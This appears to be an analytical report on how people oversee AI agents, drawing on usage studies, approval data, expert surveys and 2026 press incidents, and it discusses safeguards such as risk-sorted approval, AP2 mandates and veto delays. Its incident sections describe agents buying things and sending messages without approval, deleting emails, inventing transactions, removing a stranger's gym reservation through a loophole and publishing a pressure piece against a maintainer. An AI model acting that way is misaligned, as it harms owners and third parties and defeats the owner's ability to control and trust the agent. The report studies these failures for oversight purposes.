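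Like the override rate, a high approval rate does not by itself show how carefully people review. The important question is whether they refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic tested something close to this in a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

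The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real owner, but they knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not for what. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which also makes its product more convenient. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the figures, accepted that constant requests for confirmation wear people out and do not produce safe behaviour. The drop over a session is the most useful finding for personal agents, because it suggests that each additional prompt makes the others less effective.

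Users treat plans differently from permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work. They see a plan once, before the work starts, and it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. They can judge it because they know what they want. A permission prompt may be the fortieth that day and concern a technical command whose effects the user would have to work out.

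Still, a user may reject a plan because she wants to add a detail or has changed her mind, not because she found a danger in it, and rejecting it takes little effort. The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they catch the bad ones. If an AI agent shopping for insurance began by saying "I will look for the cheapest policy, with or without flood cover", its owner would at least have a chance to object.

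Many Claude Code users let it run commands without asking for permission. By June 2026, about half of those who used it from the command line had written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

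In February, Anthropic described experienced users as active monitors, and in August it described many users as approving by reflex. Both descriptions can be true, since someone may approve forty commands by reflex and still stop the agent when it goes in the wrong direction. But both also supported the case for a product with fewer prompts. Independent researchers would need to plant errors in auto-approved sessions and count how many of them users stop in time to find out how much oversight remains.

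### Errands for a browser agent

Programmers are a small part of the public that companies hope will use personal agents. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied a broader group, the users of Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can click, type, send emails and buy things. Five of the six researchers worked at Perplexity. The study covers 9 July to 22 October 2025. The researchers classified every request from 100,000 agent users in which the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application.

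Personal matters made up 55% of requests, work 30% and education 16%. By subject, productivity came first with 36%, followed by learning (21%), media (16%) and shopping (10%). The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%.

Six of the ten most common tasks were searching for something or summarising it. Making a purchase was not in the top ten, so it featured in at most about 3% of requests. Of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, people mostly delegated gathering and analysing information, and less often the final decision. This is a modest form of delegation, but it still lets the agent choose which options people see.

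Yang and colleagues found that people who got Comet in July made nine times as many agent requests, on average, as those who got it in October. Much of this difference arose because the July group had up to 15 weeks to make requests, while the October group had less than three. Per day of access, the July group made less than twice as many. The remaining difference could reflect enthusiasm rather than dependence that grew with experience, since the July group included subscribers who paid $200 a month and people who had joined a waiting list.

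There is better evidence that people delegate a wider range of tasks over time. Requests shifted from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers, and users who started with work or study tended to stay with it. This evidence is still uncertain because the study ran for only 15 weeks and covered the start of the academic year, when Perplexity was promoting Comet on campuses.

The study did not measure whether users reviewed what their agents did. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of agents on the market, reports that Comet does not ask for approval once the user has started it, whereas ChatGPT Agent stops before sensitive operations. Because Comet users get no such prompts, a low level of approval in a product like this would reflect its design more than its users' behavior. Yang and colleagues also warn against inferring how much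 people automate, since someone may give the agent a few pieces of a job and do the rest herself.

Both products are American, as are most of those in the published research. Yang and colleagues found far more users per head in richer countries, but *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence about Chinese platforms, so global habits may differ.

Muse reached a wider public much faster. By October 2026 it reportedly had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada, about a quarter of whom used it daily. Daily use is a good measure of how attached people are to a social network, but it is harder to interpret for an agent that works while its app is closed. An owner who opens Muse every morning may be checking what it did overnight, while one who has handed over her insurance, bills and appointments may not open it for a month and would be counted as if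 she had lost interest. Retention, the share of users who are still active after some weeks, is also ambiguous, because it shows that people find an agent worth keeping but not whether they supervise it.

### Agents at work

Most adoption figures measure only whether a firm uses AI, and a firm can run agents while keeping every reviewer it had. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census Bureau data showing that AI use among American companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% by August, when the figure for all businesses was 22%. These numbers include firms that only use chatbots. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* asked about agents and found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling them, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%, which means that many firms have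 not yet seen the kind of gain that would put pressure on their rivals.

Usage records show that adoption is uneven. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of OpenAI's agent Codex, which began as a programming tool and now also drafts documents and analyses data. The researchers, who were OpenAI staff and paid contractors, compared people with personal accounts, people with business accounts and OpenAI's own workers, in June 2026.

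| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of all text produced by Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

All three groups could use similar models, so the model alone cannot explain the differences. Johnston and colleagues point to access to files, managers' expectations, skills and procedures for checking work. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations take time to adapt, but that time can be short. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. The company had been promoting Codex with training sessions and let staff use it as much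 as they liked. Staff responded to this encouragement, and the data contain no sign that rivals forced the change.

People are also handing over larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of sampled personal users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. These figures come from a small sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data, and they don't show whether the agent completed the work.

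Agents are harder to monitor when they take on larger jobs or when several run at once. On an average day, OpenAI workers at the 99th percentile had agents running for a combined 71 hours, or almost nine hours of agent work for each hour of an eight-hour working day. A worker at that level can set limits beforehand and inspect the results afterwards, but can no longer follow most of the work as it happens and intervene. This happens because there is too much work to review, even if no one has decided to stop reviewing it. The median OpenAI worker, with 2.5 hours of agent activity on the day the researchers examined, is well short of this point.

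There is less evidence about the reviewers themselves. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews with people who build agents for uses such as insurance claims and customer care. Anthropic summarizes the study as finding that these agents are simple and supervised by humans. The respondents were describing their own systems, many skipped questions, and the study predates the agents of 2026.

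Some firms have moved review to the end of the work. Anthropic's August article describes customers that let Claude Code run with an automated check instead of approval prompts. At Adobe, agents build and verify pricing pages, and engineers review the finished changes. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents work overnight and people review the results in the morning. These are success stories chosen by the supplier, but they show how a firm can stop approving individual actions without removing its reviewers. The danger is that the final review becomes the only one, and the coding experiments suggest that people miss most errors that automatic tests do not catch.

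Anthropic also reports that, among business customers, people who used the automated check submitted about 25% more code changes than those who did not. If the check caused the increase, firms that insist on approving each action lose a noticeable amount of output, which is consistent with the competition argument. But keen and productive programmers are likely to be the first to try such a feature, and more changes need not mean more useful software. The comparison also covers only approval prompts, so it does not show how much a firm would gain by dropping the final human review as well.

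### What experts expect and companies admit

Usage records cannot show how much the loss of human control worries people who study it. In late 2025, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the following five years, including the loss of human agency. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers over three rounds, a procedure known as the Delphi method.

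The five risks that the experts considered most severe were dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Loss of human agency was not among them. Even if governments and companies took practical measures against the risks, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 5% for all 24 risks. It was above 10% for only five, which did not include loss of agency, so the estimate for loss of agency was between 5% and 10%.

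The scale suits some risks better than others. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. A million households that no longer understand their own insurance would not qualify. Five years is also a short time for a process that its theorists call gradual. The modest ranking is therefore weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. The percentages also summarise opinions, not observed frequencies.

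The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities, and a 16.6% chance of catastrophe if nothing changed. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race between AI developers or states to build and deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The ten travel companies that stop checking quotations fall outside that definition, or at most at its edge, so the high rating should not be assumed to cover them.

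The panel considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. For personal agents, this would mean that the owner bears the consequences but others control most of the ways to address them.

Large companies say much less. *Unmitigated?*, by many of the same researchers, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, collected mainly in early 2026, for any acknowledgement of the same 24 risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error from 54% to 70%. The test was not demanding, since a company could acknowledge a risk without saying what it was doing about it.

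Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, privacy and the devaluation of human creativity. Almost no company mentioned competitive dynamics. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged that AI might pursue goals people do not want. Some of the best-known developers were missing because their shares were not publicly traded.

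Company statements are a poor guide to whether firms still review what their agents do. A company that omits a risk from its annual report may still know about it and be managing it, and its lawyers may advise against listing dangers that no law requires it to disclose. A company can also easily write a paragraph about responsible AI without reviewing its agents' work. The comparison does show that companies have adopted AI faster than they have begun to discuss its risks in public. Investors and regulators who rely on these statements would learn almost nothing about the loss of human control.

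### Stated caution and actual use

Most participants in the laboratory studies wanted to keep decisions for themselves. Earlier research had also suggested that people give AI minor tasks and keep the consequential ones, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo. Anthropic describes a pilot in which it let outside researchers analyse roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026 without reading them. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found, however, that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, with legal and financial questions especially prominent.

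People can bring a serious matter to an AI without letting it decide, so what they do does not necessarily contradict what they say. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, the person set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude produced before using it. Most of this use was closer to consulting an adviser than to giving an agent authority to act. But even when people directed the work, they differed in how well they understood the result. Someone who edits a letter to her landlord without understanding its legal argument still makes the decision but has only partial control.

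Claude also did the classifying in this study, and nobody could check its labels against the conversations. Whether a task counts as consequential or minor depends heavily on how the researchers worded the question.

What people say and what they do differ most clearly when control is tedious. Claude Code users who leave approval prompts on are in effect saying that they want to approve each action, and they then approve nearly all of them. Yet they send back more than a third of plans. People seem willing to say what they want and to object when an agent proposes something else, but much less willing to inspect each step. If surveyed, people will probably say they want to stay in control, because saying so takes no effort. Researchers would learn more by asking a representative sample how many minutes a week they would spend checking an agent's work, and then comparing their answers with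 the time they actually spent.

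## Reported failures of personal agents

Usage logs record how often people approve or interrupt an agent, but rarely what happened after the owner missed a mistake. Press reports and first-hand accounts from 2026 describe some of these cases, in which agents disclosed private information, bought things nobody had approved or harmed strangers. Most of these failures had one of four causes: an ambiguous instruction, a gap in the rule about when the agent had to ask permission, a false report by the agent, or a goal the agent could reach by acting against someone else's interests.

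### Ambiguous instructions

A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes how an agent posted Shane Mac's checking and savings balances to a team channel, along with the costs of work on his house and his regular bills. Mac, who runs a start-up, had used Grok Bot since August without trouble. He had set up two agents. Personal CFO, which posted the information, could read his bank accounts but not move money. Chief of Staff worked in his company's Slack, a messaging service for offices.

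The agent had confused chat groups with similar names. Mac wrote afterwards that it "handled an ambiguous instruction badly" and said the Grok Bot team had told him they had fixed the problem.

Mac could have stopped the message if the agent had shown him which group was about to receive it. But agents typically ask before they buy or delete something, not before they send a Slack message. Giving the agent read-only access was a sensible precaution against it spending money, but it couldn't stop the agent from repeating what it had read. Mac thought he had kept his personal and work agents apart, so he had no reason to watch for a leak between them.

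Shalini Dinesh, a mother in Austin, had a better outcome when she used Muse to organise her son's thirteenth birthday party. Muse merged two invited children with the same first name into one guest, but she checked the list and corrected it. The list was short, she knew who was coming, and the party had not happened yet, so her review met several of the conditions under which people catch an agent's mistakes.

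### Gaps in the approval rule

Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, returned a swimsuit to an online shop and asked Instinct to suggest alternatives from the same site. Instinct picked a bikini and sent her a link to approve the purchase. She told the Journal that she never approved it, but she received an order confirmation. By her account, Instinct sends an approval link for anything it buys with a credit card, and this time it paid with store credit.

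If she is right, the rule covered a method of payment, but she wanted to control whether she bought anything. The two usually coincide, and software can recognise a card payment more easily than a decision its owner cares about. Benning had seen the proposal and had not agreed to it, so closer attention would not have helped her.

A rule can also fail because it exists only as an instruction to the model. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her crowded inbox she should delete or archive. According to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* (2026), the agent began deleting emails itself very quickly. Her request left the decision to her, but the agent had enough access to delete emails without her approval.

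An agent's unapproved action can lose a customer's trust even when it does no damage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* records that Instinct sent an innocuous email from the account of Katie Jacobs Stanton, an investor, without checking with her. She then disconnected her email from Instinct. Spear Street Technology, which runs Instinct, later said it took such concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions.

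The Paypers reports that Meta says its Muse agent must get the user's approval before it buys anything or sends an email. Yet one Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it had mistakenly signed up his dog for insurance at $888 a month, when he had been paying $200, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. Meta answered that its staff use versions of Muse that the public does not have. Meta's promise and the employees' reports may therefore both be true, but customers cannot tell from them whether the public version ever had the same fault.

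Approval rules also tend to cover what an agent does more than what it reads. Another Meta employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she did not recall connecting to Muse. Reuters investigated with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, and described the results in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. On an Android phone, Muse took the text of Signal messages from the phone's notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's tools for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

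Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. The owner had given a permission during setup, before she could know what the agent would do with it. Meta's defence does not cover the case of Jason Aten, a technology columnist, who had refused Muse permission to read the messages on his Mac. Muse read them anyway. Business Today's *Meta's Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages* reports that Meta called this a bug. Apple has since restricted the tools that Muse used on the Mac.

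### False reports

Once an agent has acted, its owner often depends on the agent's account of what it did. According to Reuters, Meta employees said that Muse had told them about transactions that never took place and had made up prices for things they did buy, which cost them money. Owners could catch such errors by checking the agent's message against a receipt or bank statement. But they use a shopping agent partly to avoid looking at the shop's own page, where they would have seen the right price.

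An agent's false report can be hard to distinguish from a leak. One employee used Muse for regular updates on fishing weather and tides. One update also included the balances of a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account, although he had never discussed banking with Muse or shared an account with it. Meta said that many such messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that it had already dealt with them. It described the examples as isolated incidents. Neither Reuters nor the employee could determine whether the balances were invented, which would have harmed nobody, or leaked from a stranger's accounts.

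Matt Fredrikson, who founded the AI security company Gray Swan AI, suggests in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that users ask an agent for a plain-language summary of how it completed its tasks. This may uncover a misunderstanding like the one about Mac's chat groups. It is much weaker protection against false reports, because an agent that invents a purchase can also invent the steps that led to it. Fredrikson monitors his own agents with separate tools that his company builds.

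### Harm to other people

Andrew Bird, of Melbourne, ran OpenClaw with a Claude model and sent it instructions through WhatsApp. According to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, which relays a BBC report, he had already used it for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings when he asked it to book popular Pilates classes. The gym's website limited how far ahead members could book, but the system behind it did not enforce the limit. The agent told Bird that it had reserved classes months past the limit.

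Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent replied that it had found the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", and had moved Bird to third. The test removed that person from the top of the list. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, they would have had to rejoin behind everyone already waiting, and nothing suggests that anyone told them why their reservation had vanished.

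Before the other member lost their place, the agent's message about the classes months ahead had shown Bird that it would bypass the gym's rules. He could have told it to follow them before he asked for anything else. He should have had another chance to stop it just before the cancellation, but the agent answered his question by experimenting on a live system. An approval prompt might have helped if it had mentioned the other member. A prompt that only offered to move him from fourth place to third would have been easy to accept.

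The Indian Express interprets the case as a problem with how the agent pursued its goal. Bird chose the goal and let the agent decide how to reach it, but did not agree to every possible method. A receptionist given the same request would probably have refused to remove another member. Many of the human agents in Köbis and colleagues' experiments similarly refused to cheat.

The Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), used the case to illustrate specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. It advised people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to approve their actions, particularly where other users may be affected. This advice is reasonable for an owner who wants to avoid harming others, but it does not help the person in first place, who could not approve or refuse the agent's actions.

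Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, called the incident "pretty fun" and said that it could have happened with other agent software and that the latest models from leading companies usually reject such behaviour. But if the BBC's account is correct, Bird's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then a recent model from a leading company. According to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*, Anthropic declined to comment, and the gym's software supplier said that it doesn't discuss specific security matters. Bird had the agent write to the supplier about the flaw.

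The story may not be accurate. Bird works in the AI business, which made many readers suspicious. The incident dates from April but became widely known only in August, and Bird has deleted his blog post about it without explaining why. Nobody has identified the member who lost the reservation. The description of the cancellation also came from the agent, and agents sometimes report things that did not happen.

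In an earlier OpenClaw case, in February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a long post attacking the character of Scott Shambaugh, who had turned down its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The project accepts new code only if a person can show that they understand it. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

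The agent had its own accounts, so it could publish without using its operator's. The operator later came forward. According to Longterm Wiki, which summarises a later post by Shambaugh, the operator had neither ordered the attack nor reviewed it, and let the agent run for six more days after it appeared. The operator would have had a chance to stop it if each post had needed approval, or if they had checked the agent's blog during those six days. The claim that nobody ordered the attack suits the operator and is hard to check, because the operator has deleted the machine the agent ran on. The agent had also switched between models from several companies, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), so no supplier could see everything it did.

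Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that he was unusually well prepared because he recognised the writer as an AI agent, knew how such agents worked, and could spend hours that day on a reply. Most people would have had more trouble. Earlier the same month, Steinberger had described OpenClaw as unfinished and blamed the main security breaches on users who had not read its guidance, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). Shambaugh was not an OpenClaw user, so reading the guidance could not have protected him.

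Owner review is a poor safeguard in cases like these because the owner sees only the result. If Bird's agent had reported only that he was now third, he would have had no reason to complain. Owners have much more reason to report an unwanted swimsuit than to investigate a pleasant surprise, so harm to third parties probably goes unreported more often than harm to owners.

### How owners found out

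In a second incident, Instinct made Benning a restaurant reservation in New York for an evening when she had other plans, even though it had information about those plans. The table compares how Benning, Mac and Bird discovered what their agents had done and how much of it they could put right.

| Incident | How the owner found out | What could be put right |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balances on Slack | An employee sent him a screenshot | Colleagues had already seen the figures |
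| Unwanted swimsuit | A confirmation email arrived | She could not cancel the order and hoped to return it |
| Unwanted dinner booking | The agent told her | The restaurant agreed to waive its no-show fee of $50 a head |
| Cancelled gym reservation | The agent told him | The agent could not restore it |

None of these owners caught the problem by reviewing the agent's work beforehand, but that doesn't mean they had grown lazy. According to the argument that people gradually lose control, owners stop checking because an agent performs well. That may describe Mac, who had used his agent for weeks without trouble. Benning had been offered a choice and had not taken it, and Bird was never offered one. Much of what failed was the requirement that the agent ask its owner, which a supplier can change for all its customers at once.

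All three could also stop using their agents whenever they liked and make future decisions themselves. Their difficulty was mostly in undoing what the agents had already done. Stanton regained control of her email by disconnecting it, but the message had already gone. Instinct kept Claire Vo's emails after she disconnected her Google account, though according to the AI Incident Database, the last stored email predated the disconnection. All three people still knew how to do tasks such as booking a class or buying a swimsuit, so their experiences are not evidence that delegation becomes permanent.

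### How often agents fail, and why people use them

Case reports cannot show how often personal agents fail. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about Muse, many of them from a group that Meta set up for reporting problems, while the public had downloaded the app over 10 million times. Dividing posts by downloads would not give a failure rate, because the posts came from employees and nobody has counted the failures that went unnoticed or unreported. Benning estimated that Instinct works perfectly 90% of the time, which would mean one failure a week at ten errands a week, but this is one customer's impression. Journalists also prefer strange failures to dull ones, so they are unlikely to report that an agent sold its owner's bicycle for too little.

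The reports describe people delegating to save themselves time and trouble, and don't show that competition made anyone delegate. Bird found booking classes a chore. Chris Franco, an entrepreneur who spoke to CBS News, let his agents search his inbox for subscriptions. They found several unused ones in ten minutes, a job he thought would have taken him hours. Jesse Levey, who founded a health company, tried to have Muse manage his three children's activities, but gave up when he saw how many apps he would have to connect. When he asked Claude for a more powerful agent, it suggested hiring a part-time household manager.

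The gym case shows how an agent that is convenient for its owner could put pressure on other people. Members who joined the waiting list by hand were unknowingly competing with someone whose agent could remove them from the list. If they had found out, some might have wanted their own agents, either to defend their places or to take other people's. The gym could prevent this by checking who cancels a reservation.

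## Limits and checks built into agents

Agents use too many websites to rely on every site to close loopholes like the gym's, so suppliers have built limits and checks into the agents themselves. These range from asking for approval to having a second AI system check the first, and they differ greatly in how much of the owner's attention they need.

### Approval sorted by risk

An approval prompt protects the owner from mistakes she can recognise in time, but it interrupts her for every action. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worried that people who must approve every small action would start approving by reflex. Muse therefore asks for approval only for more sensitive actions. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), purchases need approval every time, but for other tasks the owner can let Muse act without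 asking and choose how long that permission lasts.

Sorting actions this way requires a measure of risk. Tomašev and colleagues suggest several, including how serious a failure would be, how hard the result is to check, and whether anyone can undo the action. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, can't be undone. Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check that replaces most of its approval prompts, relies heavily on reversibility. Anthropic says the agent can read and search files freely, and can edit files within the project because the programmer can review and reverse the edits later. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the automated check.

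A rule that sorts actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, describes how Matt Robb let Muse handle something he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb did not realise that anyone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used one he had already given. Permission to answer buyers might cover each message in such an exchange, even though the messages together arrange for a stranger to come to the owner's home.

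Nuro, the self-driving company, tried sorting agents' actions by risk before auto mode existed. Its engineers hated approval prompts, but the company thought skipping them was too dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one engineer built a tool that sent each action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person. Engineers then see far fewer prompts, but this is worthwhile only if very few of the actions the model approves are harmful.

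### Where to spend review time

Software that sorts an agent's actions can make human review easier. In a hypothetical case, an agent takes 200 actions a day, 2 of which are harmful. Its owner can spend 30 seconds on every action, which takes 100 minutes, or let software flag 20 actions and spend two minutes on each, which takes 40 minutes.

| | Review everything | Review flagged actions |
|---|---|---|
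| Actions reviewed each day | 200 | 20 |
| Harmful actions among them | 2 | 1.8 |
| Share of those that she catches | 40% | 80% |
| Time spent | 100 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Harmful actions stopped | 0.8 | 1.44 |

Reviewing only the flagged actions stops almost twice as many harmful ones as reviewing everything, in less than half the time. This result assumes that she catches a larger share of harmful actions when she has longer to look and when about one action in 11 is harmful instead of one in 100. If she still caught only 40%, she would stop 0.72 harmful actions a day, slightly fewer than by reviewing everything. The result also assumes that the software flags the right actions. If it flagged only one of the two harmful ones, she would stop 0.8 a day, and sorting would save her time without making her any safer.

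If the agent takes ten times as many actions, she needs 400 minutes, or most of a working day, to review the flagged ones, and 5.6 harmful actions still get through. To keep her review to 40 minutes, the software would have to flag only 20 of the 2,000 actions and still include 18 of the 20 harmful ones. Nine out of ten flags would then be correct, so there would be little need for her to confirm them.

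Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers a general theory of how to use scarce review. One of its formulas gives the smallest share of an agent's output that someone must review to reach a required quality:

K/N ≥ (p − s) / ((1 − s) · c)

where K is the number of outputs reviewed, N the total, p the required share of correct results, s the agent's success rate without help, and c the share of errors the reviewer catches. In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of its errors, and 80% of the results must be correct. The reviewer must then check at least 85% of the output. If the agent were right 75% of the time, 31% would be enough. But if the reviewer caught only 40% of the weaker agent's errors, checking everything would raise quality to just 73%, so the owner would need a better agent, a better reviewer or a lower standard.

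The formula assumes that reviewed outputs are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, so flagging likely errors well can reduce the amount of review needed. Azevedo also derives how much of each kind of task an agent should handle under review. Up to a ceiling set by the agent's record, the amount is proportional to s√(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of those tasks the agent gets right. This is highest when the agent is right 75% of the time. Review rarely finds anything when the agent is nearly always right, and most of the work needs redoing anyway when it is usually wrong. If an agent gets 75% of insurance comparisons and 99% of restaurant bookings right, the comparisons would get more than three times the weight of the bookings.

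This basic version treats all tasks as equally important. If one mistake on a task could leave an owner without flood cover, she should spend more time on it than this version suggests, even if the agent rarely gets it wrong.

Azevedo's most useful idea for owners is masking, where a reviewer's corrections hide how often the agent is wrong. If an agent scores 67% unaided and its reviewer catches 70% of its errors, the finished work scores 90%. An owner who looks only at the finished work may decide that the agent no longer needs a reviewer, and the score will then fall back to 67%. She should base the agent's authority on its record before corrections. That record also goes out of date, particularly with a hosted agent whose supplier can replace the model.

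The theory simplifies a great deal by assuming that every result is either right or wrong, that the agent's underlying ability stays constant, and that the reviewer catches the same share of errors however much she has to check. Real reviewers catch a smaller share as prompts accumulate. Azevedo supports the theory with simulations and a partly reconstructed workflow, so it still needs a test with human reviewers.

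### Mandates with limits and an end date

A mandate records in advance what an agent may do, within what limits and until when. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a system of signed mandates for purchases. Work on turning it into an industry standard has moved to the FIDO Alliance. AP2 uses a Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the payment companies how it may pay.

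When the owner will not be present for the purchase, the process has five steps.

1. The agent turns her request into open mandates, which state limits such as a budget and the permitted cards.
2. She signs them on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, which is separate from the shopping agent.
3. The agent chooses a product, and the merchant sends it a signed record of the exact checkout.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout with its own digital key. A cryptographic hash, a code calculated from the checkout's contents, ties the Checkout Mandate to it, so a change to the contents would show.
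5. The merchant and the payment companies compare the closed mandates with the limits she signed, and can reject a purchase that breaks them.

An owner who is present can approve the final checkout herself. The open mandate names the agent's key, so another agent cannot use it. Eco, a payments company, says version 0.2 recommends the shortest expiry that still gives the agent time to finish the job.

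AP2's main advantage over an ordinary instruction is that companies outside the agent check the limits. OpenClaw could delete Summer Yue's emails, although she had asked only for suggestions, because there was no outside check to stop it. Under AP2, if an agent misunderstands its budget, the payment companies can refuse the payment. The separate Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent buys as well as how it pays, might also have helped Annica Benning. Her agent apparently asked for approval before paying by card but not before using store credit. But these protections apply only when the shop and the agent both use the protocol. An agent can avoid them by using an ordinary website as a person would.

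This protection requires the owner to think of her limits in advance. A sample mandate in an earlier version of AP2 is for "some cool red shoes in my size", requires that they be refundable, and sets an exact expiry time. A merchant can check the refund terms and the time, but not whether the shoes are cool. The householder by the river could set a limit of £450 and an expiry date, but her mandate would protect her against losing flood cover only if she thought to require it and insurers listed it in a form software could compare. The signatures would prove that she had authorised the purchase, even if she had not understood what the policy left out.

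An expiry date on an agent's authority returns the decision to the owner even if nothing has gone wrong, which a spending limit cannot do. If her agent's authority to choose insurance ends each March, she has a regular occasion to look at the policy and decide whether to delegate again. But she can renew that authority with a tap without looking at the policy, and she needs to remember enough about insurance to review it well.

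### Delays that allow a veto

A veto delay, level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, gives the owner a set time to block a decision before the agent acts on it. She does not have to respond if she has no objection.

If the householder misses an approval prompt, the agent does nothing, but if she misses a veto notice, it proceeds. Neither is always safer. Ignoring a request to approve new insurance may leave her house uninsured when the old policy runs out, while ignoring notice of a switch may lose her flood cover. Her agent could avoid both risks by making the less dangerous outcome the default, which here means renewing the existing policy unless she chooses another.

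A delay can also let someone reconsider a decision in a better state of mind. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a proposal by Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT Sloan, called Reflective Escrow, in which the agent holds a proposed decision and the reasoning behind it before anyone acts on it. Schrage gives the example of a finance chief who, late at night, wants to clear 17 open decisions so she can go home. An agent told to clear the queue would be acting on a wish that came from tiredness. A delay until morning would let her judge the same decisions when rested. Schrage pairs the escrow with an Agent Charter, which sets out what the agent may decide alone and what it must refer to a person.

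Schrage's proposal is theoretical, but the general idea has some support from research presented by his MIT colleague Renee Gosline, in which well-placed friction improved results with little loss of efficiency. The loss would be much greater when people compete for scarce things. An applicant whose agent waits an hour before asking for a flat will lose it to someone whose agent asks at once, so people will probably use delays more for renewals and large purchases than for anything urgent.

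### Undo and logs

An undo feature lets the agent act immediately and the owner reverse the action later. Programmers can easily undo an agent's changes. Purchases are harder to undo, but suppliers can make some of them reversible. SiliconANGLE reports that Muse pays through Link, a tool from the payments company Stripe, which issues a single-use card number for each purchase and guarantees free returns. The owner still has to notice an unwanted purchase and send it back. No such service could undo the disclosure of Robb's address to his buyer.

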